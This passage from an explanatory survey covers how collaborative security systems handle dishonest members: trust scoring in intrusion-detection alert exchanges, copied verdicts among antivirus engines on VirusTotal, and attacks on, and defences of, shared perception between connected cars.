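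This defence makes the network ignore small attacks. Alerts spread widely only when an attack hit more than 30% of the monitors. When it hit between 15% and 30%, many monitors received alerts, but too few to treat the attack as confirmed, which required five different random numbers. The designers can lower these thresholds by making monitors communicate more, but the attacker then sees more responses too. Shmatikov and Wang argue that every decentralised exchange faces this trade-off.

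This is a serious drawback if most attackers behave like those in the logs that Katti and colleagues studied, where each network had attackers in common with only a few others. An intruder who attacks only the hospital, the bank and the university would never come near the 15% mark. A small closed group whose members exchange alerts directly would catch him, as long as he hadn't taken control of one of them.

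The random numbers also can't be used to verify who sent them. Shmatikov and Wang consider an attacker who floods the network with invented numbers to draw out real alerts, and point out that he would mostly get his own numbers back. But five invented numbers seem to be enough to make other monitors falsely detect an outbreak. Lincoln and colleagues' repositories have a similar weakness, since they accept alerts from anywhere and strip out the origin. The researchers warn that an attacker could send many fake alerts to get an innocent system blacklisted.

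### Testing members with known answers

Members can discount a liar only if they know who sent each report and how good that sender's earlier reports were. *Trust Management for Host-based Collaborative Intrusion Detection* (Fung, Baysal and colleagues, 2008) describes a peer network designed on this principle. A monitor that is unsure about an alert asks its acquaintances to rate the alert's severity from 0 to 1. It occasionally sends them a test, which looks like a real request but uses an alert whose severity it already knows.

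The monitor grades each answer to a test as 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 or 0. The acquaintance's trust value is the weighted average

(sum of *S*k × *F*^*t*k) / (sum of *F*^*t*k),

where *S*k is the grade of answer *k*, *t*k is its age and *F* is a forgetting factor, 0.9 in the simulations. If ages are in days, an answer from a week ago counts 0.9⁷ = 48% as much as one from today.

Acquaintances may also answer "don't know". These replies pull the trust value towards 0.5, which is the value for a stranger:

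trust = (average − 0.5) × (1 − *x*)^*m* + 0.5,

where *x* is the share of "don't know" replies and *m* sets how much they count. With *m* = 0.3, a member with an average of 0.9 who says "don't know" 45% of the time still has a trust value of 0.83. A poor monitor gains a little by admitting ignorance, so it has a reason not to guess, but it can never rise above 0.5 this way.

When real answers come in, the monitor ignores everyone whose trust value is below 0.8 and averages the rest, weighted by trust and by proximity, since neighbours are likely to face the same attacks. Suppose the bank asks about an alert. The hospital, with trust 0.95 and proximity 1, rates it 0.9. The university, with trust 0.85 and proximity 0.5, rates it 0.2. The result is

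(0.95 × 0.9 + 0.425 × 0.2) / (0.95 + 0.425) = 0.68,

whereas a plain average would give 0.55. A fourth member with trust 0.7 would have no influence at all.

Fung and colleagues simulated 30 monitors, ten each of low, medium and high skill, which exchanged only tests for 100 days. The trust values settled after 40 to 50 days. The researchers then simulated one attack a day against every monitor for 50 days, and counted a monitor as infected if it rated a high-risk attack as low risk or no risk. By the end, almost no monitors were infected when they weighted answers by trust. More were infected when they pooled answers without trust values, and more still when each worked alone. In a second run, ten skilled monitors always reported the opposite of their actual assessment. Infections rose among monitors that pooled answers without trust values, but stayed very low among those that used them.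 The experiments modelled monitors as probability distributions rather than using working detectors, and the dishonest monitors never varied their behaviour.

The tests supply something the radio engineers lacked, a way to measure each member's detection and false-alarm rates. Fung and Boutaba (2013), in *Design and Management of Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks*, use these rates to weight the answers, much as the Chair-Varshney rule does, and set the threshold by the cost of each kind of error. The monitor raises an alarm if the probability of an attack is at least

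*C*fp / (*C*fp + *C*fn),

where *C*fp is the cost of a false alarm and *C*fn that of a missed detection. If a missed detection costs nine times as much, the threshold is 10%. Suppose that 5% of doubtful alerts are real attacks, and that the bank consults two members who each detect 80% of attacks and raise false alarms 10% of the time. If both report an attack, the probability is 77% and the bank raises the alarm. If they disagree, it is 8.6% and the bank does not. In simulations, this rule produced more false alarms than plain or trust-weighted averaging but fewer missed detections, and had the lowest total cost.

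### Members who betray, or lie now and then

A member may behave well until others trust it and then start lying, either because its owner planned this or because somebody has broken into it. The forgetting factor is meant to limit the damage. If a member with a perfect record starts scoring zero on every test, its trust value falls to 0.90 after one day, 0.81 after two and 0.73 after three, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so the others stop listening. An earlier scheme by Duma and colleagues gives old and new experiences equal weight and computes trust as (good − bad) / (good + bad). With the same threshold, a member with 500 good answers could give 55 bad ones before the others dropped it, which would take 11 days at five tests a day.

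Fung and colleagues tested this by adding ten skilled monitors that turned dishonest on day 110. Trust in them fell faster than under Duma's scheme, and the network recovered its accuracy sooner. *Towards Trust-aware Collaborative Intrusion Detection* (Vasilomanolakis, Habib and colleagues, 2017) describes a later version of Fung's scheme that also sends more tests to a member whose trust has begun to fall.

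An attacker chooses when to strike, so two days of undeserved trust may still be all he needs. Forgetting also helps him recover afterwards, since by the same formula three days of honest answers raise his monitor's trust value from 0.73 back to 0.80. He can avoid exclusion altogether by having the monitor answer only a fifth of its messages falsely, tests included. If it answers the rest correctly, its trust value stays at about 0.8 indefinitely. Raising the threshold would allow fewer false answers, but would also exclude honest members of moderate skill.

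In *Design and Evaluation of Advanced Collusion Attacks on Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks*, Meng, Luo and colleagues (2016) tested random poisoning, in which members lie at random. Their simulated network had 20 monitors, each handling 100 messages a day, with tests sent at 10 or 20 a day. On day 45, three skilled monitors began lying. When they lied every time, their trust scores all quickly fell below the threshold of 0.8. When they lied half the time, two lost some trust but stayed above the threshold, while the third fell below it around day 55 and rose back above it about a week later. In a real network of 25 monitors at an information centre, none of the three monitors that lied at random fell below 0.8.

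Meng, Luo and colleagues attribute the liar's high trust value to the small share of tests among the messages. That share explains how much harm he can do between tests, but not why his trust value stays high. A member who lies half the time and can't recognise the tests also lies in half of the tests. If false answers scored zero, his trust value would settle near 0.5. For it to stay above 0.8, his false answers must have scored at least 0.6 on average.

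The grading may well have been that lenient. Vasilomanolakis and colleagues give the formula from a later version of Fung's scheme. In its simplest setting, the grade is 1 − *g*^*e*, where *g* is the gap between the given and the correct answer and *e* increases with the difficulty of the test. A liar who turns a correct 0.6 into 0.4 still earns 0.8 at *e* = 1. A liar who answers 0.2 when the correct answer is 0.9 earns 0.16 on an easy test (*e* = 0.5) and 0.51 on a hard one (*e* = 2). If Meng, Luo and colleagues graded similarly, stricter grading might have caught their liars, but it might also have lowered the grades of honest monitors that struggle with hard cases. They suggest sending more tests, which adds traffic, or drawing on other evidence, such as whether a member's machine sends malicious packets.

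Trust values are useless if members can tell tests from real requests, because a liar can then answer every test correctly and every request falsely. To prevent this, Fung and colleagues send tests at random times and make them look like real requests. This may not stop colluders. If the bank sends a real request to all its acquaintances at once but tests them one by one, two colluding acquaintances can tell which is which by comparing their messages. Fung and colleagues argue that collusion can't harm their network because each monitor relies on its own tests, but they left experiments on collusion for later.

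A dishonest member can also answer one monitor normally and another falsely. *Enhancing Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks against Insider Attacks via Trust Management* describes such members and reports that they kept their trust values above the threshold. This kind of lie does the most harm where monitors rely on one another's opinions of a member, because the monitor that got honest answers will recommend the dishonest member to the others.

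### Free riders and fake identities

A free rider uses other members' findings without contributing work of its own. In a test-based network, it could pass each request to its own acquaintances and return their combined answer, much as some antivirus engines have copied each other's verdicts. The bank would then count the same opinions twice. Fung and colleagues acknowledged this problem but didn't solve it. In the later design, each monitor divides its limited time among those who ask for help according to how much it trusts them and how much they help in return. When Fung and Boutaba raised one simulated member's capacity to help from 3 units to 30, the help it received grew almost in proportion. This discourages members from ignoring requests, but a member that only relays good answers would still appear to be giving a lot of help.

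Companies have a similar worry, that a competitor may benefit from detection work it didn't pay for. *TRIDEnT* therefore proposes a market in which members sell live streams of alerts. A seller advertises the type of detector, the type of network and the price, and can refuse a buyer it distrusts. Buyers put down a deposit, which gives them a reason to rate the stream afterwards, and others consult the ratings before they buy. The proposal contrasts this with the exchanges in use in 2019, including IBM's and Facebook's, which relied on a central operator and did not provide for incentives or trust.

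New members of the market must also destroy a small amount of cryptocurrency when they register, which makes fake identities more expensive. Shmatikov and Wang likewise assume a limit on the number of captured monitors, and suggest that an exchange could enforce it by charging for membership and checking addresses. In Fung and colleagues' network, an authority issues one identity per internet address, and newcomers start at 0.5, well below the threshold. A skilled monitor needs about 15 days to reach 0.8. Fung and colleagues conclude that building up trust for many fake identities would take a lot of effort. But one good detector could answer the tests for a hundred identities, so the attacker would mainly need a hundred addresses, which someone who controls a hundred infected computers already has.

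An exchange can also ask for references on new members. Vasilomanolakis and colleagues describe a scheme by Perez and colleagues in which a group of monitors asks other groups how a newcomer behaved there. In simulations, the scheme remained accurate when up to about 20% of monitors were malicious. References spare newcomers a long probation, but colluding monitors can give false ones.

### Coalitions that vouch for each other

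The survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) describes two ways that members can collude to manipulate reputations. In collusive boosting, they praise one another to raise their own reputations. In collusive slandering, they work together to damage someone else's. Either can make reputations unreliable in an exchange that averages its members' opinions.

Cordero, Traverso and colleagues (2018), in *Sphinx*, designed a trust mechanism to detect coalitions of sensors that lie about each other's reliability. In their evaluation, it punished dishonest sensors promptly as long as most sensors were honest. It also punished them when more than half were dishonest, if they belonged to several separate coalitions.

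Dishonest sensors are easier to deal with when they form rival coalitions, because their reports conflict. Suppose four of ten sensors are honest and the other six form two coalitions of three, each giving good reports of its own members and bad reports of everyone else. The honest sensors are a minority, but they are the largest group whose reports agree. If the six formed a single coalition, it would be the largest such group, and as with the yes-or-no findings discussed earlier, nobody could tell from the reports alone which side was honest.

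Test alerts can settle that question. In Fung and Boutaba's simulations, the later version of the test-based scheme still detected intrusions well when most of a monitor's acquaintances were malicious, which the original version and Duma's scheme could not do. Cordero and colleagues designed *Sphinx* to detect false opinions about members' reliability, so it does not address random poisoning, in which a member might lie about alerts half the time but say nothing false about other members.

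## Antivirus engines that copied each other's verdicts

A liar in an alert exchange has one vote unless he invents identities or finds accomplices. On VirusTotal, a website that runs suspicious files through dozens of competing antivirus engines, a single wrong verdict has gained more than a dozen extra votes without fake identities or accomplices, because other companies copied it.

An antivirus engine is a program that checks whether a file is malicious. The Spanish security company Hispasec launched VirusTotal in 2004 with a handful of engines, and Google bought it in 2012, according to Abrams's *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths* (2017). VirusTotal now uses over 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services, according to its *How it works* page. Anyone can upload a file and get a report that lists each engine's verdict by name and the number of engines that flagged the file, such as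 34 out of 72. VirusTotal leaves it to the reader to decide how many votes make a file malicious.

VirusTotal also forwards malware to the companies whose engines missed it, and these companies can receive their competitors' verdicts automatically. VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) restricted this service to companies that put their own engine on the public site, and told them not to copy one another's detections without checking. New engines also need a certificate or independent reviews. *Recommendations when including detection technologies in multi-scanner services*, from AMTSO, the industry's testing-standards body, adds that the certification test should not use the multi-scanner service's own samples, because an engine could pass by memorising other engines' verdicts on those samples.

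This sharing can spread a correct detection quickly. Abrams describes a malicious file that three of 39 engines flagged on 5 June 2017 on a service similar to VirusTotal. Four days later, 34 of 61 engines on VirusTotal flagged it. We can't tell from the total whether some thirty laboratories had examined the file by then, or a few had and the rest followed them.

### Kaspersky's clean files

A German computer magazine tested how far antivirus engines follow one another. It created a harmless file, asked the Moscow antivirus company Kaspersky to label it malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 engines flagged it. Kalkuhl, then an analyst at Kaspersky, describes the test in *Way better malware testing* (2010).

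Kaspersky then ran a larger test of its own. It made 20 harmless programs, added false detections for ten of them and uploaded the files to VirusTotal. After ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged the falsely labelled files. These figures come from Kaspersky, as relayed in *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a post on WeLiveSecurity, the blog of its competitor ESET. Reuters later reported the same number of companies, citing Kalkuhl's January 2010 presentation in Moscow.

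ESET, which was not among the followers, thought the result was less dramatic than it sounded. Several companies had flagged only one or two of the ten files, and one had only called the files suspicious. A laboratory that receives tens of thousands of samples a day may also adopt a rival's verdict provisionally and drop it once an analyst has looked at the file. But the false labels may have affected other files too. At least two products reportedly went on to flag another trivial program built with the same compiler and settings, and ESET wondered whether they had started treating the compiler's output as suspicious.

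Kalkuhl blamed product tests. Some testers used hundreds of thousands of files, far too many to examine, so they classified many of them by counting how many engines flagged them. A company that correctly passed a clean file then lost points if its competitors had flagged it, so copying a false alarm improved its score. Kalkuhl and David Harley of ESET later agreed, in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that testers should use smaller sets of files that they had properly checked.

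Kalkuhl did not object to companies looking at each other's verdicts. If ten engines identify a file as a particular kind of malware, an analyst knows where to start. Even when a company copies a verdict without checking it, the copy will often protect its customers. The people harmed are those who count the verdicts and assume that each engine examined the file separately.

### Doctored files and an accusation

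In August 2015, Reuters reported a much more serious claim from two former Kaspersky employees, who asked for anonymity. They said that for more than ten years the company had tricked rivals into classifying harmless files as malicious, most actively between 2009 and 2013. By their account, researchers added malicious code to a common piece of software and sent the altered file anonymously to VirusTotal. Rival engines would flag that file, and an engine that could not tell it from the original would then disable the original on customers' computers. The two also said that Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies that he thought were copying his software.

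Kaspersky denied running any such campaign. It told Reuters that it had been a victim itself in November 2012, when somebody manipulated it into misclassifying files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Its co-founder called the report "complete BS" (VentureBeat, *Kaspersky CEO false positives affected us too*). The company acknowledged the 2010 test, but described it as a one-time experiment with harmless files and said it had made the experiment public afterwards. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both companies had experimented with ways to expose vendors who blindly accepted rivals' findings, which is less serious than sabotaging customers' computers.

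The evidence that somebody was doctoring files is better. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's antimalware research, told Reuters that in March 2013 many customers complained that Microsoft's antivirus program had quarantined their printer software. After about six hours, he found that somebody had inserted malicious code into a copy of the software. Over the following months, his team found thousands of other good files that had been altered in a similar way. Avast found doctored network drivers, and AVG's former technology chief described waves of bad samples, about four a year, that ended in early 2013. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer attack, and none of the companies identified the culprits.

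The doctored file *fooled* Microsoft's engine, in the sense used earlier, and copying could have spread the mistake. The former employees said that Microsoft was a target because many smaller companies followed its verdicts. A company that copied Microsoft's verdict on the printer software would have disabled its own customers' printers without seeing the doctored file. By 2015, security executives told Reuters that false alarms had become much less of a problem, partly because companies no longer accepted competitors' verdicts so readily.

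### A year of daily verdicts

*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) measured how closely engines' verdicts are related. The researchers had VirusTotal rescan 14,423 Windows programs daily for 13 months. Users had first uploaded the programs to the site on 31 August 2018, and about half were flagged by at least one engine that day. Each engine's verdicts on each file formed a sequence of 0s (clean) and 1s (malicious). The researchers divided the sequences into weeks, described each week by the number of changes in either direction and the longest runs of 0s and 1s, and compared the 65 engines on these numbers.

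Sixteen engines fell into five groups with almost identical sequences. Three groups are pairs with an obvious connection. ZoneAlarm, for example, uses Kaspersky's engine, and AVG and Avast had merged. A fourth group contains Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee products. The largest contains BitDefender, ESET-NOD32, GData, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan, and on average any two of these six had nearly identical sequences for 98% of the files. Half the files started out with no detections, which would produce some agreement, but not 98%. Counting each group as one voter reduces the 65 engines to 54 voters. Under a looser standard of similarity, 28 engines merged into a single group, which would leave 38 voters.

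Zhu and colleagues used the order of verdict changes to find which engines might be following others. When one engine changed its verdict on a file and another made the same change within seven days, they counted this as influence. AegisLab, Arcabit, Comodo and F-Secure often changed after other engines had, and no engine led all the rest. The researchers also looked for engines that moved towards a verdict another had held steadily for a week. This effect was weak, but stronger for changes from clean to malicious than for the reverse.

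None of this proves copying. Two laboratories may receive the same new evidence, and one may be slower to act on it. AegisLab and F-Secure also changed their verdicts more often than any other engine, so they would more often follow another engine by chance, and the influence score doesn't correct for that.

The names that engines give to files also hint that their verdicts have a common origin. Abrams uploaded a prank program that only displays a message and shouts something embarrassing. Seven engines called it "Gen:Variant.Zusy.Elzob.14268". Laboratories working separately would be very unlikely to choose the same five-digit number.

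### Ten votes from four sources

Suppose ten engines scan a file, and a reader treats it as malicious if at least five flag it. Each engine alone detects 80% of malware and flags 5% of clean files. The formula for independent radio sensors gives the first row of the table below.

Now suppose that six of the ten engines copy a seventh engine's verdict, while the other three still analyse the file themselves. The seven always vote together, so the count passes the threshold of five if they flag the file and falls short if they don't. The other three votes can't change the result, so it is only as accurate as the engine being copied.

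| How the ten engines vote | Rule | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independently | 5 of 10 | 99.4% | 0.006% |
| Seven share one verdict | 5 of 10 | 80% | 5% |
| Seven share one verdict, counted once | 2 of 4 | 97.3% | 1.4% |

The ten votes contain four engines' worth of information, but a reader can use it only if he knows which votes are copies. Copying also makes it easier to get a clean file blocked, because an attacker can fool the one engine that the others copy instead of five independent engines.

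The results are worse if the engines copy only "malicious" verdicts. Suppose all seven analyse the file, but each adopts a "malicious" verdict from any of the others, as the product tests encouraged. A clean file then goes unflagged only if all seven engines judge it correctly, which happens 0.95⁷ = 70% of the time. The other 30% of clean files each get at least seven "malicious" votes. Detection rises to nearly 100%, so the system may look excellent to anyone who tests it only on malware.

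### Counting to a threshold

Researchers who need labelled files usually label a file malicious if at least *t* engines flag it. Zhu and colleagues found 93 papers that described how they used VirusTotal's verdicts. Of these, 82 used this rule, and 50 set *t* = 1. With that threshold, 42% of the files in the year-long study changed label at least once. With *t* = 2, only 3% did, and the share stayed below 10% up to *t* = 31.

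A stable label may still be wrong, so Zhu and colleagues also tested files they knew to be malicious or harmless. They made 120 new samples by disguising existing ransomware with obfuscation tools, which scramble a program's code without changing what it does. When they mixed these samples with 156 ordinary harmless programs, thresholds from 2 to 15 worked well. Then they replaced the ordinary programs with 80 harmless ones disguised with the same tools, as software makers sometimes do to protect their code. About three-quarters of the engines flagged at least some of these. To keep at least 95% of the flagged files truly malicious, *t* now had to be between 45 and 55, and the rule then caught only about half the ransomware. Many engines apparently treated the disguise as evidence of malware, a mistake they could share without copying each other.

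A threshold between 2 and 15 offers little protection against copied verdicts, even where it works well otherwise. The group of six engines can meet any threshold up to six on its own. The German magazine's harmless file had more than 20 detections, so it would have counted as malicious at every threshold from 2 to 15.

The best threshold also changes over time. *Maat* (2020), a study of labelling methods for Android apps, points out that a fixed threshold goes out of date whenever VirusTotal changes its list of engines. VirusTotal added nine engines and removed four while Zhu and colleagues were collecting their data. Researchers still use fixed thresholds, and *MH-1M* (2025), which presents a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, still describes each engine as examining files independently. Its researchers had earlier compared thresholds from one to eight by training a malware detector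 on each set of labels and measuring its performance. Such a comparison can't reveal copied mistakes if the same labels are used to train and test the detector, because a detector that reproduces the mistakes is scored as correct.

### Keeping verdicts independent

VirusTotal could store each engine's first verdict on a new file before showing that verdict to the other companies, and keep it next to any later one. The first verdicts would not be copied from other engines' verdicts on that file. But they would be less accurate, since in Zhu and colleagues' tests the engines detected more of the disguised ransomware on the last day than on the first. A reader could count the first verdicts as separate evidence and consult the later ones for the best-informed opinion.

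Blind judging would not stop ZoneAlarm and Kaspersky from voting alike, because they run the same engine. To reveal this, each verdict would need a record of whether it came from the company's own analysis, a licensed engine or a competitor's finding, and which engine or competitor. A reader could then count origins rather than verdicts, as in the last line of the table. The record would also help undo mistakes. If Kaspersky withdrew a false label, everyone who had relied on it could find out and look again. At present a correction may take much longer to spread than the accusation did. Abrams notes that scanners can keep flagging a website long after somebody has identified it as dangerous, and gives the example of a legitimate care home whose site had been hacked.

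A company that copies verdicts without checking them has a reason to leave the copying out of the record. Others could detect it by looking for verdicts that keep changing together, or by planting false labels on harmless files and seeing who repeats them, as Kaspersky did in a 2010 experiment. The alert exchanges test their members with known answers in much the same way. But the planted labels are themselves false findings, so whoever plants them has to make sure that the copies are removed afterwards.

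## Connected cars that share what they see

Unlike antivirus engines scanning the same file, two cars on the same street have different evidence. A driverless car typically measures its surroundings with a lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. If a parked van blocks the pulses, the car can't measure the pavement behind the van, but a car coming the other way may have a clear view of it. In collaborative perception, nearby cars, and sometimes roadside sensors, radio their findings to one another, and each car combines what it receives with its own measurements.

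*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) mentions road trials in Germany, France, the United States and Japan. But *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a review of about 400 publications, found that researchers still evaluate their systems mainly in simulation and on prepared datasets.

### What the cars send each other

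In *early fusion*, cars share their raw lidar measurements. This gives the recipient the most information and usually the most accurate results, but it takes a lot of bandwidth. If a scan has 100,000 points and each point takes 16 bytes, a car that scans ten times a second must send 16 megabytes a second. The recipient can partly check the points against the laws of optics. For example, a laser beam that hits a solid object shouldn't also return points from behind it. An attacker who simulates the beams properly can pass this check.

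In *late fusion*, each car finishes its own analysis and sends only a list of boxes, each giving the position, size and direction of one detected object. Twenty boxes might take less than a kilobyte, and the recipient can compare each one with its own measurements of that spot. But the list leaves out whatever the sender wasn't sure about. If two cars each get a few reflections from the same cyclist, neither may have enough to report the cyclist, even though their combined reflections would have been enough.

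Most research is on *feature-level fusion*, a compromise in which cars exchange the feature maps described earlier. These maps compress well and keep much of the detail that boxes lose, but they are the hardest to check. A car that receives a single map can check little more than whether the numbers are within their normal range.

*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) measured the gain from sharing feature maps in simulated traffic at an intersection. It used average precision, a score that rises towards 100 as a detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. A car scored 63.5 alone and 81.3 with five honest collaborators. When one of the five was hostile and the car had no defence, the score fell to 39.7, much worse than the car did alone.

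### Invented and erased cars

A false contribution can make the recipient detect a car that doesn't exist and brake hard, or miss a real one and drive into it. Digital signatures don't prevent this, because they prove who sent a message and not whether it is true. Zhang, Jin and colleagues simulated groups of three to five connected cars, one of them hostile. The attacker tried to invent or erase a car within 30 metres of the victim, with these success rates:

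| What the cars share | Inventing a car | Erasing a car |
|---|---|---|
| Raw measurements | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Boxes | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The last row follows from recipients pooling everybody's boxes and removing duplicates. An attacker can add a box but can't delete one that an honest car sent. The radio sensors had the same problem when a single vote was enough for an alarm.

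In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) tested a less conspicuous attack on feature-level fusion, in which the attacker shifts the apparent position of a real car by 0.5 to 2 metres. In single frames of simulated traffic, the detected box landed close to the attacker's target in 75–94% of cases, depending on the cars' fusion network. In traffic recorded on real roads, the rate was 76%.

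A half-metre shift in one frame would hardly matter, but if a neighbouring car seems to move towards the victim's lane in several consecutive frames, the victim's software may predict that it is about to cut in. The researchers replayed logged traffic with shifts of at most half a metre per frame. In 19–50% of the simulated scenarios, the software predicted that the other car would come within three metres, close enough to trigger emergency braking. This happened in only 7–11% of the scenarios recorded on real roads.

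They also tested the attack in a driving simulator where the victim could react. In 9 of 12 runs on a clear road, the victim braked needlessly, and on average it lost about half its speed within a second. In ten other runs, a stopped car partly blocked the lane and the attacker made that car appear to be out of the way. The victim braked late in four of these. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact. The simulator had only two connected cars, the victim and the attacker, so no honest third car could contradict the false data. Honest cars may not help much, though, since up to three of them weakened the attack only slightly in the single-frame tests.

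### Comparing maps of free and occupied space

Cars can check one another in a way that members of an alert exchange cannot, because they are all measuring one physical scene, and a patch of road can't be both empty and occupied. Zhang, Jin and colleagues based a defence on this, called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD):

1. Each car draws a map of the road from its own lidar. It marks clusters of points above the ground as occupied, and the ground between itself and the nearest obstacle in each direction as free. Everything hidden or too far away, for example beyond 50 metres, is unknown.
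2. It sends this map to the others along with the motion of each object, so that they can correct for the fraction of a second between their scans.
3. Each recipient looks for patches that one car marks as free and another as occupied. It raises an alert and leaves these patches out when it merges the maps, unless its own map covers them, in which case it trusts its own.
4. It compares the merged map with the objects its network has detected from the shared data. A detected car on free ground may be an invention, and an occupied patch with no detected object may be a car that somebody has erased.

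The attacker can send a false map as well, but it will conflict with the honest ones.

The researchers report an overall detection rate of 91.5% for CAD, with false alarms in less than 3% of cases. In simulated traffic, however, it detected 80–85% of invented cars but only 38–43% of erased ones. One likely reason is that an invented car covers about ten square metres of road that other cars have marked as free, whereas the area they mark as occupied by a real car is smaller, because their lidar may reach only its near side.

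CAD also has to ignore small conflicts, because maps from honest cars never line up perfectly. In the 2026 study, the threshold was about 2.7 square metres. Moving a four-metre car half a metre sideways misplaces a strip of only two square metres, which is below that threshold. CAD detected 5–13% of the attacks in the replayed scenarios, at a setting where it also raised an alarm in 5% of harmless cases, so it did little better than chance.

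Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose a defence that checks only objects that could affect the car's route and compares the different cars' feature maps around each one. At the same false-alarm rate, it detected 58–84% of these attacks in simulation and 49–53% in real traffic. It missed most attacks that used a weaker version of the single-frame attack, but that version also succeeded less often.

Even when CAD finds a conflict, the receiving car may not be able to tell which map is false. It can take a majority vote among the cars that can see the disputed area, but this fails if honest cars are not the majority there. It could slow down at every conflict, but then an attacker could make it brake just by sending false maps.

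### Random groups that agree with the car's own view

Li and colleagues designed a defence called ROBOSAC, in which a car checks shared data against its own view. The car first detects objects using only its own lidar. Then it picks a few collaborators at random, adds their feature maps and runs the detection again. If the two results are similar enough, it accepts the combined one. Otherwise, the group probably includes an attacker, so the car tries another group. If it runs out of time, it uses its own result.

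How many draws this takes depends on how many collaborators the car wants at once. Suppose there are ten, two of them hostile, and it wants four. Of the 210 ways to pick four cars out of ten, 70 avoid both hostile ones, so a random group is entirely honest one time in three. The chance that *N* draws all fail is (2/3)^*N*, which falls below 1% at *N* = 12. The same calculation for other group sizes, at the 27 milliseconds per draw that Li and colleagues measured on their graphics card, gives:

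| Collaborators wanted | Chance that a random group is all honest | Draws for 99% assurance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 3 | 0.08 s |
| 2 | 62% | 5 | 0.14 s |
| 4 | 33% | 12 | 0.32 s |
| 6 | 13% | 33 | 0.89 s |
| 8 | 2% | 205 | 5.5 s |

Li and colleagues' data has five frames a second, which leaves time for about seven draws per frame. A car looking for four honest partners would need three draws on average, but would sometimes run out of time before finding them. A lidar that scans ten times a second leaves half as much time per frame.

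The paper's formula treats each pick as independent, so it underestimates how many draws are needed when there are few collaborators. With five collaborators, one of them hostile, it gives nine draws for a 99% chance of finding a group of four without the hostile car. But only one of the five possible groups leaves that car out, so nine draws succeed 87% of the time. The rate in the paper's experiment was 89%. Reaching 99% would take 21 draws.

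ROBOSAC worked well against the attacks it was tested against. With one of five collaborators hostile, a car that looked for three honest partners in up to seven draws scored 77.3, close to the 78.0 it would have scored with three partners it knew to be honest. A network trained to resist one kind of attack scored only 43.2 against another kind, while ROBOSAC scored 74.5.

To choose a group size, the car needs a rough estimate of the share of its collaborators that are hostile. It can get one by starting with everyone and trying smaller groups until one matches its own view. *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the estimate by repeatedly halving the group. The car tests each half against its own view, accepts a half that matches, and splits a half that doesn't, until it has isolated the hostile cars. Finding two hostile cars among 100 this way takes fewer than 30 checks. Finding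 two among ten can take 14 or more, so testing each car separately would be quicker.

Hu, Tao and colleagues also tested a task in which the car labels each patch of its surroundings as road, vehicle, building and so on. A car on its own scored 37.1 out of 100, and an honest group scored 40.5. Under attack, the group scored 14–30 without the defence and 38–39 with it. So the defended car gained only one or two points from collaborating, and it was slightly worse at recognising pedestrians than a car on its own.

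ROBOSAC and CP-uniGuard are both designed for attacks that change the result drastically. In 2023, Li and colleagues warned that a subtle but dangerous attack could get past ROBOSAC, though they knew of none. Shifting where cars appear, as in the 2026 study, is such an attack. ROBOSAC detected at most 5% of the shifted cars in single frames, and a defence that keeps trust scores, as some alert exchanges do, did no better.

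### When the car's own measurements may be false

An attacker with a laser can also deceive the car's own lidar, which makes accurate reports from other cars look false. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each frame with the previous one. Traffic changes little in a fraction of a second, so most objects should still be there. The score is the number of objects that match divided by the number of distinct objects across both frames. If each frame has ten objects and nine match, the score is 9 / (10 + 10 − 9) = 0.82. Frames that had not been attacked scored about 0.8, and attacked frames rarely scored above 0.3, so the method raises an alarm below 0.35.

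After an alarm, the car works out which contributions to leave out, and its own may be among them:

1. It splits all the cars, including itself, into two groups and runs the detection on each. A group passes if its result resembles the last good frame.
2. It records how often each car has been in a group that passed. A hostile car should never be in one.
3. It estimates the number of hostile cars from the share of passes. In a random split, each of *k* hostile cars has an even chance of landing in the other group, so a group is free of them all with probability (1/2)^*k*. If a quarter of the recorded results are passes, the estimate is two.
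4. It uses Bayes' theorem to turn each car's record into a probability that the car is honest.
5. In the next frame, it puts the most suspicious cars, as many as it has estimated, in one group and the rest in the other. If the estimate is too low, there is still a hostile car among the rest, both groups fail and the estimate rises.

The car stops testing once the estimate has settled and equals the number of cars that have never passed. Until then, it uses only contributions from cars that have passed at least once.

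In tests with five cars, two of them hostile, the attacks cut average precision from 81 to between 11 and 17. The defence raised it to 69–72, compared with 56 for a car on its own. It identified every hostile car, even when four of the five were hostile or when the hostile cars attacked only every third or fifth frame. With two hostile cars, it misjudged 6% of the honest cars as hostile.

The method needed 2.5 checks per frame on average, against 7.1 for ROBOSAC and 6.7 for an earlier version of the halving method. But ROBOSAC was measured when finding all the honest cars at once, which is its hardest task. With so few cars, testing each one separately would have taken no more than five checks. The new method is considerably slower with larger groups. At five frames a second, it took about 100 frames (20 seconds) to settle with 15 cars and up to 500 frames (100 seconds) with 20. Cars passing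 in opposite directions would often be out of range by then.

The method does not need an honest majority because the last good frame provides outside evidence, which the radio coordinator lacked. That frame has to be correct, however, and Yu and colleagues assume that the first one is. The driving simulations suggest that an attack can do serious harm even when successive frames stay similar, which Yu and colleagues argue cannot happen. Shifting one car by half a metre per frame would leave nearly every object matched, yet shifts of that size were enough to make the victim brake on a clear road.

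### Blind spots

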